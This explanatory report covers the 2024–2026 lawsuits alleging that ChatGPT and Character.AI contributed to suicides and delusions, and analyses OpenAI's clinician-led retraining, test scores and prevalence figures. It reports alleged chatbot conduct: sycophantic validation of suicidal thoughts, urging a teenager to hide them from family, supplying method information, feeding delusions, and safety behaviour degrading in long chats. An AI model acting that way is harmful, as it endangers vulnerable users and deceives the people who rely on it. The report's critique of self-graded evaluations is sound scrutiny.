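# How AI developers changed chatbot responses to users in crisis after the 2025 lawsuits

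## The lawsuits and the failures they alleged

Many people talk to chatbots about personal troubles, some of them during a mental health crisis. Starting in October 2024, families in the United States sued OpenAI, which runs the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT, and Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. The families alleged that conversations with a chatbot had contributed to suicides, delusions and other harm.

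OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products while suits were pending. OpenAI retrained its models with clinicians' ratings, moved some sensitive conversations to other models, and added parental controls and age prediction. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. How much of the problem better training can fix depends on what went wrong. The earliest public evidence of that comes from the complaints and an August 2025 post by OpenAI. In a complaint, plaintiffs argue only their own side and choose which parts of a chat log to show.

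### The suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two co-founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She claimed that the chatbot's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users about it. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. In a later motion, which appears alongside the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they call hers the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI company.

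In May 2025 the judge let those claims go forward and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Lawyers read the ruling differently on one point that matters for every later case. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court found that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of product liability law, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open when the case settled. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* dates the settlements to January 2026 and notes that the companies admitted no wrongdoing. (The Tech Justice Law Project still listed the case as active on 18 February 2026, perhaps because the paperwork was unfinished.)

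By then, other families had followed Garcia in suing. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three new federal complaints over two days in September 2025. Suits against Character.AI, including one in Colorado, continued after the settlements.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model he was using, validated those thoughts, urged him to hide them from his family and gave him information about methods, sometimes along with a crisis resource.

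They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected much of this as it happened. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that Adam had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The two sides' figures do not contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred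 times and still give a dangerous answer on other occasions.

Until then, few plaintiffs besides the Raines had sued OpenAI on such grounds. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v AI companies* (2025) counted five product liability suits against Character.AI and Google on 2 November 2025, and one against OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project lists seven more suits that Garcia's two law firms filed against OpenAI four days later. Four concern suicides. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead: Amaurie Lacey was 17, Zane Shamblin 23, Joshua Enneking 26 and Joseph Ceccanti 48. In the other three suits, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks allege that ChatGPT fed delusions. The harms alleged across the three cases include involuntary commitment and debt.

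Only two of the first eight lawsuits against OpenAI, Raine and Lacey, involve minors. Parental controls and age checks would not have helped the people in the other six.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued in late 2025, one in state court and the other in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his belief that people were plotting against him. A federal judge let the two cases run in parallel in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

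On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of the California suits so that a single judge could manage their shared questions, and paused them until that judge was appointed. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because strict product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care, but traditionally does not cover services. No jury appears to have heard any of these allegations, based on press coverage through early December.

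On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their central charge is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

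### What produces a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on an enormous amount of it. At this point it can continue a conversation in almost any voice, including a cruel one. Developers then teach it how to behave in conversation, a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good replies and reward it for replies that human raters or other models prefer. Each round adjusts the model's internal numbers so that similar replies become more likely. Because post-training only changes how likely replies are, a reply it has made rare can still appear, particularly in a situation unlike the examples.

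OpenAI sets out how its models should respond in a public rulebook, the Model Spec, and some of its rules are stricter than others. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. The Raines similarly argue that because ChatGPT reliably declines to print song lyrics, OpenAI could have made it stop conversations about self-harm too. The comparison shows that OpenAI can choose how strict a rule is, but it is less useful for deciding what the rule for a suicidal user should be. A request for lyrics is easy to recognise and refusing it harms nobody, whereas distress often emerges gradually, and ending the conversation may leave the person with nobody to talk to.

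In *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, Orlins, a public defender whose newsletter takes the families' side, alleges that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of forbidden content in February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died. If the allegation is right, the policy itself may have been a problem, because it may have allowed the model to keep talking about suicide. But removing a topic from a list of banned subjects is very different from permitting instructions.

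A classifier is a separate model that works alongside the chatbot. It reads a message, an image or a draft reply and returns a score, such as the probability that the content concerns self-harm. The developer sets a threshold and decides what happens when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also interrupts more harmless ones. By the Raines' figures, 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%, so a rule with a 90% threshold would have acted about one-eighth as often as one with a 50% threshold, but either would have acted on some messages. If the family's account is accurate, the system lacked an instruction to end or escalate the conversation when a user's own messages scored high.

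Chatbot products also include hotline links, reminders to take a break, account settings for teenagers, and memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. Engineers can change these features without retraining the model.

### OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025

OpenAI published a description of its safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), on the day the Raines sued (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. It had also trained them to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. It said that classifiers blocked replies that went against this training, with stronger protection for minors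 and people using ChatGPT without an account, and that ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions.

OpenAI said its human reviewers examined conversations in which a user planned to harm someone else. The reviewers could ban accounts or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI wrote that these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and gets a hotline number, but many messages later gets an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

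OpenAI also admitted to two gaps in coverage. First, its early work had concentrated on acute self-harm. If a user who had not slept for two nights said that he was invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might respond with curious questions, which could reinforce the belief. Second, OpenAI had specified one ideal behaviour for users of all ages. It added protections for minors only later, and they applied only when it knew that a user was under 18.

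These concessions are unusually specific for a company facing a new lawsuit, but OpenAI did not say how long a conversation had to run before the safeguards weakened, or how often its classifiers missed. Its only figure for replies in a crisis was that GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model that month, produced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The post does not give a baseline or define "non-ideal", and a cut of just over a quarter would leave almost three-quarters of such responses in place. OpenAI published fuller figures in October 2025, after it had retrained the model with clinicians.

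### Four kinds of failure

The Raines would object to the word "failure", because they allege that ChatGPT was working as OpenAI had designed it. In their account, it was designed to remember intimate details, act like a human and be strongly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. They quote OpenAI's concession that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". If post-training created that tendency, more post-training can presumably reduce it, provided OpenAI is willing to make the product less agreeable. The complaints and OpenAI's admissions still describe several different breakdowns, and how much training can help differs for each.

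In some cases OpenAI had no policy for the situation. OpenAI's own example is the invincible driver. The delusions that Irwin, Madden and Brooks allege also seem to belong here, as does emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot in place of other people. Training can address this failure once someone has written down what a good reply looks like. But these situations are hard to recognize, because mania can look like enthusiasm and a delusion like the plot of a novel.

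Other alleged failures involved a model not following an existing policy. OpenAI says it had trained its models since 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, and the Raines allege that their son received them anyway. Such failures are the most natural target for training because the developer already knows which reply it wants and can reward it. But training makes bad replies less frequent without eliminating them. The plaintiffs' motion cites OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With that many users, even a rare bad reply reaches people, which is the argument for backing up the model with a classifier.

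A model may also follow the policy at first and then stop. OpenAI does not explain why this happens. One plausible explanation is that the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in one tone, it continues in that tone. The Raines say that Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. Training could help if the examples include conversations of that length, which are expensive to produce and grade, and OpenAI later worked on both training and testing for long exchanges. But when a user starts a new chat, training cannot make the model respond to warning signs in an earlier chat that it has no access to, so the product has to pass them to the new chat.

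The last kind of failure occurs when the system lacks information that the user is a minor. A model can be trained to treat a 15-year-old differently from an adult, but the age has to come from the user, a parent, a document or an estimate based on behaviour. In two of the best-known cases, however, the families allege that ChatGPT had this information. The Raines say its memory had recorded that Adam was 16. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who died in April 2026, say ChatGPT had information that he was 15. They allege that he asked it directly about ending his life on 30 March and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before his death. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app in February. If the family's dates are right, the conversation probably took place with a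 newer model, months after OpenAI had begun to introduce its remedies.

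## The October 2025 retraining of ChatGPT with clinicians

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model, which it had retrained to recognise distress and respond to it more safely. This October model replaced the August model, which OpenAI had released on 15 August, eleven days before the Raines sued. Both are versions of GPT-5 Instant, which answers at once, without hidden reasoning.

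OpenAI reported the results on 27 October in a public post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and a short technical supplement with test scores, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its main claim was that ChatGPT now gave undesired responses 65% to 80% less often. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's own written guidance, whether the response is dangerous or only leaves out something the guidance asks for. The figures therefore do not show how much harm fell. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* makes the same point and adds that a better reply may come only after some of the damage is done.

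### From a list of harms to a retrained model

OpenAI describes a five-step cycle of defining the problem, measuring it, checking the approach with experts, changing the model and product, and measuring again.

To define the problem, OpenAI mapped the kinds of harm a reply might cause and settled on three areas. The first, which was new, covered psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions) and mania (a state of abnormally high energy and confidence). The second was suicide and self-harm, which its safeguards already covered but where it now paid more attention to indirect signs. The third, also new, was emotional reliance, which OpenAI distinguishes from healthy use by whether it damages a person's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. OpenAI did not make depression a separate area because, it said, its suicide work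 already covered the most acute form.

OpenAI then wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the signs of a sensitive conversation and describe ideal and undesired replies. It uses them to teach the model and to test how well the model has learned, so any mistake in a taxonomy affects both the training and the test.

OpenAI based its measurements on real conversations and user research. The conversations it was looking for are rare (it estimated that each area involves no more than 0.15% of weekly users), so small detection errors can change the results substantially. OpenAI therefore also built offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of difficult conversations for testing a model before release. It reviewed its definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts, post-trained the model, and repeated the measurements.

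On the day it published the results, OpenAI updated its public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025). It expanded the section on self-harm to cover possible delusions and mania, and added a section directing models to respect users' ties to other people. OpenAI said it was making longstanding goals more explicit, although in August it had acknowledged gaps in its safeguards for problems other than acute self-harm.

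One of the post's two sample replies is to a frightened user who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model tells him that no aircraft can do that, takes his fear seriously, walks him through a calming exercise and suggests a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line. The reply has to avoid agreeing with the user, which would feed the delusion, without contradicting him so flatly that it might drive him away.

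In the other, a user says she prefers talking to an AI over real people. The model answers that it wants to add to the good things people give her, not replace them, and then asks what makes their conversations feel easier than talking to people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected to the question because it invites a user who may be too attached to the chatbot to keep talking and to compliment it. A therapist might ask the same question to learn what the user finds hard about other people. OpenAI chose this reply as an example of a good answer, so the disagreement is about the policy, not whether the model followed it.

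### What the clinicians did, and what OpenAI left out

OpenAI has a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, worked on the retraining over several months. They wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysed the model's replies from a clinical point of view, rated the safety of replies from different models, and advised on the general approach. Each clinician did at least one of these tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many rated replies.

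OpenAI also did not say how it used the clinicians' work. It may have trained the chatbot to imitate their ideal responses, and it may have used their ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies during training. Or it may have used the ratings only to test the retrained chatbot. OpenAI wrote that its taxonomies "help us teach the model", which is compatible with all of these methods.

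OpenAI also did not say how many examples it used, which languages they covered, or how it settled cases where clinicians disagreed. According to research cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. If OpenAI's set was of that size, the judgement of a few clinicians could have shaped how ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people.

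Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the clinicians. The October model also did better on subjects unrelated to mental health, and it scored higher than the earlier model in 12 of the addendum's 13 categories of forbidden content. Its failures fell by 58% on sexually exploitative content and by 47% and 44% on the two self-harm tests. Most of the other categories improved much less than self-harm did, so the mental health work probably had a separate effect. But some of the gain on self-harm may have come from whatever made the model more careful in general.

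### Three kinds of results

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence for each area. It estimated how often ChatGPT gave undesired responses in real conversations with users, had clinicians rate replies to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests in which another language model graded the replies.

| Area | Undesired responses in production traffic | Undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, October model against GPT-4o | Automated compliance rate, August to October model | Automated failure rate | Relative fall in automated failures |
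|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | down 65% | down 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | 73% to 8% | about 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | down 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | 23% to 9% | about 61% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | down 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | 50% to 3% | about 94% |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's compliance rates, which are the share of replies that the grader judged to follow the policy. For psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. That drop of 65 percentage points is a relative reduction of 89% (65 divided by 73). The conversion is necessary because OpenAI reported its other two kinds of evidence as relative reductions in bad replies, such as a fall of 39%, which can't be compared directly with a rise in compliance.

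The production traffic figures come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI published only the percentage reduction. A 65% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The headline claim implies that 20% to 35% of the earlier number of undesired responses remained. heise online, in its article *ChatGPT*, misread it as meaning that more than 20% of replies still fell short.

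The reduction for suicide and self-harm also reflects more than retraining. OpenAI observed it while rolling out "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But it credited the model update itself for the reductions in the psychosis and mania category and the emotional reliance category.

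Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the October model with earlier ones. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so they probably count individual replies from all the models, not conversations. OpenAI again gave no starting rate, so it is hard to judge how precise the results are.

If each model wrote half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania, and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's and 24% of the October model's, a standard 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. If they rejected 10% and 6% instead, the interval would be wide enough to include no improvement. The higher rates are more plausible because OpenAI chose difficult conversations. Even at those rates, the difference between a 39% reduction in one area and a 42% reduction in another is too small to be meaningful.

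Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI wrote the tests for mental health and emotional reliance after the August model's release and ran that model on them retrospectively. The company did publish absolute scores for these tests. On psychosis and mania, the August model, which had been the default for the previous two months, failed almost three times out of four.

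The post and the addendum give different numbers for self-harm. The 77% and 91% in the table come from the post. The addendum reports two tests. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations where users express an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in those where they ask for instructions. Both of the addendum's scores for the August model are above 77%, so OpenAI must have used other conversations or another way of scoring for the post, but it did not explain the difference. By the addendum's figures, failures on self-harm fell by a little under half, which is less than the 61% from the post and close to what the clinicians found.

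### Why the automated gains exceed the clinicians'

In psychosis and mania, failures in automated tests fell by 89% and responses rejected by clinicians fell by 39%. The automated tests compared the October model with the August model, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. heise online remarked that the reason for the change in baseline was unclear.

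The different baselines make the percentages hard to compare, but they probably do not explain why the clinicians' are lower. OpenAI claimed in August that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by over 25%. If the version of 15 August kept that advantage, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement, because they compared the October model with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 bad replies, GPT-5 in August would give 75, and the October model, with 39% fewer than GPT-4o, would give 61. The October model would then be only about 19% better than its predecessor on psychosis and mania, far below 89%, though this estimate is crude because the tests differed and "over 25%" is a minimum.

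A more likely cause is that the clinicians and the automated grader applied different standards. Clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable. The grader, a language model, checks replies against OpenAI's policy and passes any that contain nothing the policy forbids. OpenAI calls this measure "not_unsafe" in the addendum, but in the post it presents the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance as compliance with its "desired behaviors", which sounds more demanding. A cold or generic reply to someone who is frightened might pass and still strike a psychiatrist as poor. OpenAI also trained the model on the policy that the grader applies, so the training prepared it more directly for the grader's standard than for the clinicians'.

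The choice of test conversations also affects the comparison between models. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". If two models each fail on 100 out of 1,000 conversations, with 20 failures in common, they are equally good overall. But on a test made up of the first model's 100 failures, that model scores 0% and the other scores 80%. A test made up of the second model's failures would reverse the result.

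Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect with 18 language models. They used one model at a time to remove the easy questions from standard language tests, then ran all the models on the remaining questions. Scores tended to fall for every model, but they fell disproportionately for the model used as the filter, and the ranking of the models became unstable. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", because anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as that model makes some mistakes.

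OpenAI's case is less extreme. The company selected failures of its "existing models", which may include others besides the August model. Phang and colleagues also found that a filtered test is especially hard for models built on the same base as the model used to filter it. The October model is an update of the August model, so it probably started with many of the same weaknesses and had to change to overcome them. The test cannot detect new weaknesses introduced by the retraining, because OpenAI collected the conversations from older models' mistakes.

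*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests, less charitably, that the rise from 27% to 92% could be due to overfitting, or training on the test itself. A model overfits when it learns the particular examples in its training data and not the general lesson. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the test conversations out of the training data, so outsiders cannot rule this out. But a model that had only memorised the test would not have improved elsewhere, and both the production figures and the clinicians' ratings point to an improvement. They support a gain of between two-fifths and two-thirds on psychosis and mania, but give no independent support for the 89%.

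### How often the clinicians agreed

OpenAI had more than one clinician judge the same replies as desirable or not. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability.

Raw agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are, because two people who guessed at random would sometimes agree too. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

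kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each clinician finds half of the replies desirable, two clinicians guessing at that rate would both approve a reply 25% of the time and both reject it 25% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. For 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa would then be (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48.

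If each clinician instead approves three-quarters of the replies, the agreement expected from guessing rises to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because both would usually approve. Kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.31, although the raw agreement is still 74%. On a scale that Jafari and colleagues use for a related statistic, values from 0.40 to 0.59 are fair and anything lower is poor. OpenAI's "fair" would fit the first case but not the second. Readers cannot check which case applies because the company did not publish the share of replies that clinicians approved or say which statistic it used.

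Clinicians outside OpenAI's panel have also shown low agreement. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition. Those clinicians were assessing actual patients, while OpenAI's clinicians had only text.

Jafari and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why clinicians disagree about chatbots in particular. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate 360 replies from four language models, including GPT-5, on eight qualities such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, well within the range considered poor reliability. The psychiatrists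 disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit disorder.

Interviews afterwards showed that each psychiatrist had consistently applied a different standard. One asked first whether a reply could hurt somebody and was lenient towards anything that could not. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The third wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Because the replies rarely did so, this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 the same low mark for setting boundaries.

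The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and the researchers present the result as an existence proof. The psychiatrists' task was also harder than that of OpenAI's clinicians, who only had to sort replies into desirable and undesirable. In addition, the intraclass correlation is low whenever the replies are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores differ by only half a point. The study therefore does not show that OpenAI's ratings are worthless. But more practice or more raters probably would not have removed the disagreement, because much of it came from different views of what a chatbot should do.

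Disagreement among clinicians limits what a score of 92% can mean. If two clinicians split over 26% of replies, each of those replies has one vote against it, so at least 13% of all votes are rejections and the average clinician approved at most 87% of the replies. On replies as contentious as the ones OpenAI's clinicians rated, a model could therefore score 92% only by one particular set of rules, not by the standard of the average clinician. But the automated tests used other conversations, and clinicians may agree more about the October model's replies than about GPT-4o's. OpenAI could resolve this by reporting how often its automated grader agrees with clinicians, but it published only how often clinicians agree with one another.

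The October model failed 8% of the mental health test, while clinicians disagreed about 23% to 29% of the replies they rated. Changing how strict the policy is could therefore move the score by more than 8 percentage points. The rise from 27% to 92% is too large for such a change to explain, but a later rise from 92% to 95% would be weak evidence that users were getting better help.

### Grading its own work

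OpenAI wrote the policy, picked the test conversations, built the grader and decided which results to publish. Steven Adler, who led safety-related research and product work at OpenAI until late 2024, had warned before the October post that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. In an essay reported in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler called OpenAI's data on distressed users a "great first step" but wrote that people deserve more than a company's word that it has addressed safety problems.

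Part of the objection is to the policy itself, since a model can comply perfectly with a bad rule. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* raises the worry that the desired behaviour is designed as much to protect OpenAI from blame as to help the user. Pointing someone to a hotline, for example, is easy to justify afterwards whether or not the person calls. OpenAI can answer that it had outside experts review its policies and that clinicians, using their own judgment, also preferred the new model's replies. This is the best evidence that compliance is related to the quality of replies, although the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled.

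OpenAI said it made the tests hard on purpose. It selected conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so that a model would not score close to 100% and leave nothing to improve. It therefore warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". heise online reported the test scores of 27% and 92% as if they described real conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. That would mean ChatGPT had failed nearly three-quarters of those users before October, which nothing OpenAI published supports.

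Using difficult tests does not answer the objection that OpenAI graded its own work, because a hard test can still apply the wrong standard and a grader can misjudge difficult replies as easily as simple ones. If the tests do not represent normal use, neither the error rates nor the 89% fall in failures can be assumed to hold there. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since its headline uses the lower figures from production traffic.

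OpenAI did publish some unfavorable results, including the August model's score of 27%, the clinicians' more modest ratings and their disagreements. The addendum also shows that the October model did slightly worse on a test of factual questions, with accuracy falling from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rising from 49% to 52%. OpenAI cautioned that its tests may change and that future results may not be comparable, and in November 2025 it rescored the same two models.

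To check the claims, outsiders would need the starting rates behind the production and clinician figures, a sample of the test conversations with the old and new replies side by side, and the grader's rate of agreement with clinicians. OpenAI has kept the tests for internal use. Its reporting had changed little by the following spring. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on the company's own difficult tests, but again omitted the rates before and after the change.

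## How many users are in crisis, and what the prevalence figures count

When OpenAI reported on the retraining, it also published its first estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. For each of its three areas, it estimated the share of users active in a given week who show such signs and the share of messages that contain them. The table converts the user shares into numbers of people, based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The Australian Psychological Society made the same conversion for the first two areas.

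| Area | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

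Adding up the users in each area gives almost 3 million, but this counts some people more than once, as OpenAI notes that some users show signs in more than one area. If the overlap were complete, the number of distinct users would be 1.2 million.

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes messages that only hint at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI did not publish the number of users who express suicidal thoughts of any kind, which is therefore probably higher than 1.2 million.

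In the other two areas, the share of users can be compared with the share of messages. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains such a sign (0.01% of messages divided by 0.07% of users). For emotional attachment, it is one in five. If these users write more than average, the proportions are lower. Either way, most of their messages look ordinary, so a detector that reads one message at a time has little evidence to use.

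All the figures are based on what people type, which is a poor guide to any one person's state of mind. They might include a novelist drafting a suicide note and would miss a suicidal person who asks only for help with a job application. Dawn's headline, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), drops the word "potential" from OpenAI's description and so presents possible intent as established.

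OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed, but it does not appear to have published newer ones. Applying the same percentages to the 1.2 billion users of September 2026 would give 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other two areas. This hypothetical calculation assumes that people who joined in the intervening year are as likely to be in distress as earlier users.

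### Why rare signs are hard to count

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company has to estimate prevalence with automated detectors, which can miss real cases and flag people wrongly. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. Precision depends heavily on specificity, the share of people without the sign being detected whom the detector does not flag.

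Suppose that 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and that a detector has 90% recall and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users, 1,500 are planning suicide, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500, or about 1,000 people. In total it flags about 2,350 users, or 0.235%, and only 57% of those flags are correct. A company that reported the share of users flagged as the prevalence would overstate the true rate by more than half.

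Precision falls further as the sign gets rarer. If the true rate were 0.07%, OpenAI's figure for users with signs of psychosis or mania, 39% of the same detector's flags would be correct, compared with only 8% if the rate were 0.01%, OpenAI's figure for messages with those signs.

OpenAI must have done better than this hypothetical detector, or corrected for its false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages would put the prevalence of psychosis and mania at 0.1% or more, ten times what OpenAI reported. One way to cut false alarms is to have a slower, more careful model or a human reviewer check everything the first detector flags. Another is to correct the total afterwards:

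true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

OpenAI did not say whether it did either, and it did not publish its recall, its precision or a margin of error. If 0.15% were the uncorrected output of the detector in the example, the true rate would be about 0.056%, or 445,000 people. If OpenAI's detector instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.30%, or 2.4 million people.

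OpenAI said in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. That balance can change over time. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds of its blocking classifiers after finding that they underrated the severity of some content. A similar adjustment to the detectors behind the prevalence estimates would raise the estimates even if users were no more distressed.

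### Comparing ChatGPT's users with the general population

In recent US government surveys, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the previous twelve months. That is over 30 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but OpenAI's figure covers only a week. The yearly share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users showed them every week, to 7.8% (52 times as high), if different users did each week. The survey figure falls within this range, so the comparison does not establish whether suicidal thinking is more or less common among ChatGPT users than among US adults.

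The surveys and OpenAI's figure for users differ in other ways. The surveys ask everyone in the sample directly, while OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject with a chatbot. The surveys ask about serious thoughts, while OpenAI counts users who show signs of planning or intent. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world, and some are teenagers.

Even a well-matched comparison could not show whether ChatGPT causes or prevents distress. People who already feel suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is private and available at any hour, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot made no one worse. A low rate could mean that ChatGPT helps people or that people in crisis avoid it.

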